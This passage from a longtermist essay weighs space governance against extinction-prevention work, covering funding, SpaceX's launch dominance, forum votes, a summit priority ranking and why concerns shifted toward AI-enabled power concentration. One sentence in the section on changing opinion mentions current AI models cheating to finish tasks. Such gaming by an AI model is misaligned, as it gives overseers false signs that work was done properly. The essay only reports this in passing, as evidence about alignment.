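Without the discount, every figure would be ten times as large. Space governance can therefore beat survival work, but only if it is extremely neglected or controls a large share of the gap. It also has to compete with work on AI-enabled coups, which addresses an earlier danger and so needs a smaller discount.

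The discount should be smaller where waiting would close off options. A superintelligent adviser might identify the fairest way to divide the solar system, but whoever had already taken most of it could ignore the advice. *How to make the future better* compares this to elections. Researchers have known for decades about voting methods that represent voters better than choosing the candidate with the most first-choice votes, yet hardly any major institution uses the best of them. People who benefit from the old rules resist new ones that would change who holds power, and better AI research would not remove that resistance.

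Companies and governments will probably decide who may mine asteroids long before anyone can claim a star, and some of these early decisions may set precedents for later negotiators. MacAskill calls such questions "baby" versions of the larger ones. AI safety researchers similarly study how today's AI models work internally, partly to develop methods for superintelligent systems. Even if most early results prove useless, the work trains people who can respond quickly when the larger decisions have to be made.

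The easiest work may be to add clauses to new treaties and laws, such as MacAskill's proposal to make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He expects few people to object while hardly anyone cares about the subject. By the time people realise that large-scale settlement is coming, it may be only a few years away, and much more will be at stake.

Nick Laing, a user who took part in the debate week, thought most work aimed at the distant future would become meaningless within about 20 years. In Tremlett's thread, Laing asked for examples of such work from 20 years earlier that still mattered. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a partial answer, since it still bars countries from claiming territory on other worlds. But its drafters were mainly dealing with the politics of their own time, and nobody yet knows whether the treaty will hold once the territory is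 valuable.

Work on flourishing may also start too late. AI safety took many years to develop as a field, and MacAskill thinks work in the most neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away. For shorter timelines, *How to make the future better* suggests that donors pay for AI systems to research such questions as soon as the systems are good enough. This research would be quick to start and could use very large sums. A donor who expects AI to do better work soon can therefore save money until then, although the plan depends on getting access to the best models in time.

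Robi Rahman, another participant in the debate week, favoured prioritising survival now because new technologies are more likely to cause extinction soon after people invent them. Once that period passes, people will have more time to improve the future. But Rahman noted that superintelligence, the main danger, might also settle civilisation's values early. If so, survivors could not count on having time to improve them later.

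### Who works on these problems and who pays

Neglectedness is easier to estimate than tractability, though the figures are still rough. Replying to Hutchinson in May 2026, MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. Many people outside those communities defend democracy, but he thinks very few of them study how AI could help with a military coup.

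This difference between a broad cause and a narrow problem also explains a dispute in Tremlett's thread. Derek Shiller favoured improving the future because few people think about how to steer towards a worthwhile one. The user OllieBase objected that nearly every political movement, including environmentalism and libertarianism, tries to do so. Shiller answered that they mostly assume the world will go on working as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people are preparing for a time when AGI is common.

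MacAskill expects governments to spend much more on survival as the dangers become obvious, because most people don't want to die. He sees no similar demand for using distant stars well. This makes flourishing more neglected but also less tractable, because it is easier to warn people about a danger they already fear than to persuade them to care about something new. Work on flourishing may also meet opposition, for instance from people who profit from owning AI systems and would resist giving those systems any rights.

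Funding follows a similar pattern. In the same supplement, MacAskill says that Open Philanthropy would not want to fund many of the areas within flourishing, though it does fund work on AI takeover and pandemics. He concludes that savings would be especially useful to someone who wants to support the neglected areas later. Research on suffering is also a small field. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Sentience Institute all work on improving the future.

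MacAskill thinks that, for most people choosing a career, their own abilities will often decide whether to work on flourishing or survival. Work on flourishing suits generalists who are comfortable with unclear problems and willing to take strange moral ideas seriously. He advises many others to build skills or savings first, or to join the better-developed fields that deal with survival. This advice is reasonable if the advantage of flourishing is near the low end of his range. If flourishing is ahead by a factor of only 3.6, someone who is five times as productive in biodefence should work on biodefence.

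Zach Stein-Perlman, who expected probes to use most of the universe's resources, was similarly optimistic about the very best research on improving the future but expected most of what people would do to be confused or doomed. A funder who agrees could support a few exceptional researchers without trying to build a large field quickly. MacAskill is more hopeful about building fields, because AI safety also began with very little to fund.

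Organisations can combine aims, as Pivotal does by running an AI safety fellowship alongside its biodefence programme. Tobias Häberli wrote in reply to Hutchinson that the biodefence fellowship focuses more exclusively on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects do. Another commenter noted that Forethought and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, work directly on the transition to advanced AI, so interest in better futures has not led them to stop working on catastrophic risk.

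Forethought is also one of the few organisations to connect space governance with advanced AI. Much other recent research on space concerns more immediate questions. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares SpaceX to the East India Company, which once dominated trade routes, and warns that governments could lose sovereignty if they ignore SpaceX's power. Researchers worried about monopoly and those worried about the distant future might therefore support some of the same rules for different reasons.

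### Launch dominance and urgency

SpaceX's lead is the best recent reason to work on space governance now. The Bennett School of Public Policy reports that the company launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space and makes 94% of US launches. According to the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that's not a problem* (2026), SpaceX put more than 2,200 tons into orbit in 2025. These figures measure actual launches rather than launch capacity, and SpaceX's own Starlink satellites account for some of the total. Even so, they make the 99% US share of launch capacity that Parrack and Davidson discuss seem less far-fetched.

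According to Forethought's podcast, the United States could use such a lead to try to "pull up the ladder" by keeping its rivals out of space. The podcast also discusses whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, since the planned Golden Dome missile defence system would include interceptors in orbit. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, using lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not to use it. If the danger is real, a treaty limiting weapons in orbit could help prevent both nuclear war and a bad division of space.

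Cheaper launches could also bring heavy industry into orbit sooner. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* discusses orbital data centres powered by near-constant sunlight, which depend on SpaceX's Starship cutting launch costs to around $100 per kilogram or less. Companies might then have commercial reasons to build large structures in space long before anyone wanted to settle another star system.

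These developments make rules for the solar system more urgent, but they are little evidence of when anyone could reach another galaxy. They also weaken the claim that hardly anyone would oppose new rules. Phenomenal World argues that SpaceX's political power offsets obstacles to its plans, including the lack of a global system for managing space traffic. SpaceX would have good reason to fight limits on asteroid mining or launches, but little reason to fight a clause about other stars. Campaigners may therefore meet the least resistance to rules whose effects are furthest away.

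### What longtermists think

In the 2025 debate week, roughly 85 people's votes appeared beside their comments. About 55 leaned towards improving the future and about 30 towards preventing extinction. This is limited evidence of opinion, because people who commented on one forum in one week are not a representative sample even of longtermists, and the vote combined several different disagreements.

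The definition of extinction caused much of the confusion, since the statement counted a future run by intelligent AI as survival. In Tremlett's thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt voted for improving the future. He thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but classed it mainly as a matter of the future's quality. William Kiely found the definition so far from ordinary usage that he ignored it and voted for preventing extinction. So two people who both wanted more work on AI takeover could have voted on opposite sides.

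Others voted against the statement for moral reasons. Some cared only about reducing suffering, and one person saw no value in adding happy lives. Colbourn thought many of those who disagreed would change their minds if they shared his belief that the chance of extinction within five years was above 50%. He suggested asking voters to estimate the risk as well, which would have made the result much easier to interpret.

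MacAskill surveyed 16 people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked them to rank nine areas by priority, as if they were deciding where to assign a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. He reported the results in a reply to Hutchinson.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | Concentration of human power through AI |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effects on reasoning, coordination and decisions |
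| 3 (tied) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents who cannot communicate |
| 9 | Space governance |

The ranking suggests that people can reject the traditional focus on extinction without making space a priority. Four of the top five areas concern AI, and biological risk, the area most clearly about extinction, came fifth. Space governance came last, even though the summit's participants were presumably more familiar with the argument for it than most people.

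MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that the respondents might not be typical of those at the summit. He combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each area points according to its place on each person's list. If one respondent had moved space governance from last place to first, its average position would have improved by half a place. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the areas were. A respondent could think space governance deserves a few specialists but still rank it last for the next available person. They might also expect people working on governance after AGI to deal with space anyway.

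### Why opinion has shifted

Hutchinson believes that longtermists in effective altruism worry less about extinction than they did a decade ago, and more about dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She offers evidence that could justify the change. AI alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, when it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current models can often work out what someone wants from a short request, and when they misbehave, their motives are usually easy to recognise, as when they cheat to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so one more person may make less difference.

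The pace of AI progress has also changed her view. Progress has been steady and fairly fast, which may give ambitious people enough time to plan how to seize control of AI but leave governments too little time to stop them. If AI had gone from nearly useless to superintelligent within days, nobody would have had time to make such plans, and if progress were very slow, governments could adapt. She also thinks the US government is unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected.

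Hutchinson also names social causes that could have changed people's priorities without good reason. The turnover on OpenAI's board made AI companies' pursuit of power more vivid, even to people who already expected it. Political division in the United States made democracy feel more urgent. As AI safety attracted supporters who cared little about the distant future, its advocates had an incentive to emphasise concentration of power, which more people find plausible than extinction. She worries that she may be following the general mood without fully understanding the reasons behind it.

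Her readers were not sure that opinion had changed in this way. Häberli agreed that it had shifted over the previous two years, but remembered more discussion of positive visions a decade ago and thought the intense focus on extinction came later. Jordan Arel suggested that some people who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists because they saw the label as a liability. Longtermists as a group would then seem to have changed their priorities even if nobody had changed their mind. MacAskill saw the shift partly as a correction, since AI safety still received far more resources than work on concentration of power.

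Hutchinson's three pieces of evidence support moving some money from preventing extinction to preventing seizures of power, which fits the ranking from MacAskill's survey. None of them concerns space, so they support work on space governance only where control of orbit or the Sun's energy would help someone take power. They therefore give a donor more reason to pay for research on launch rules than on the ownership of galaxies.
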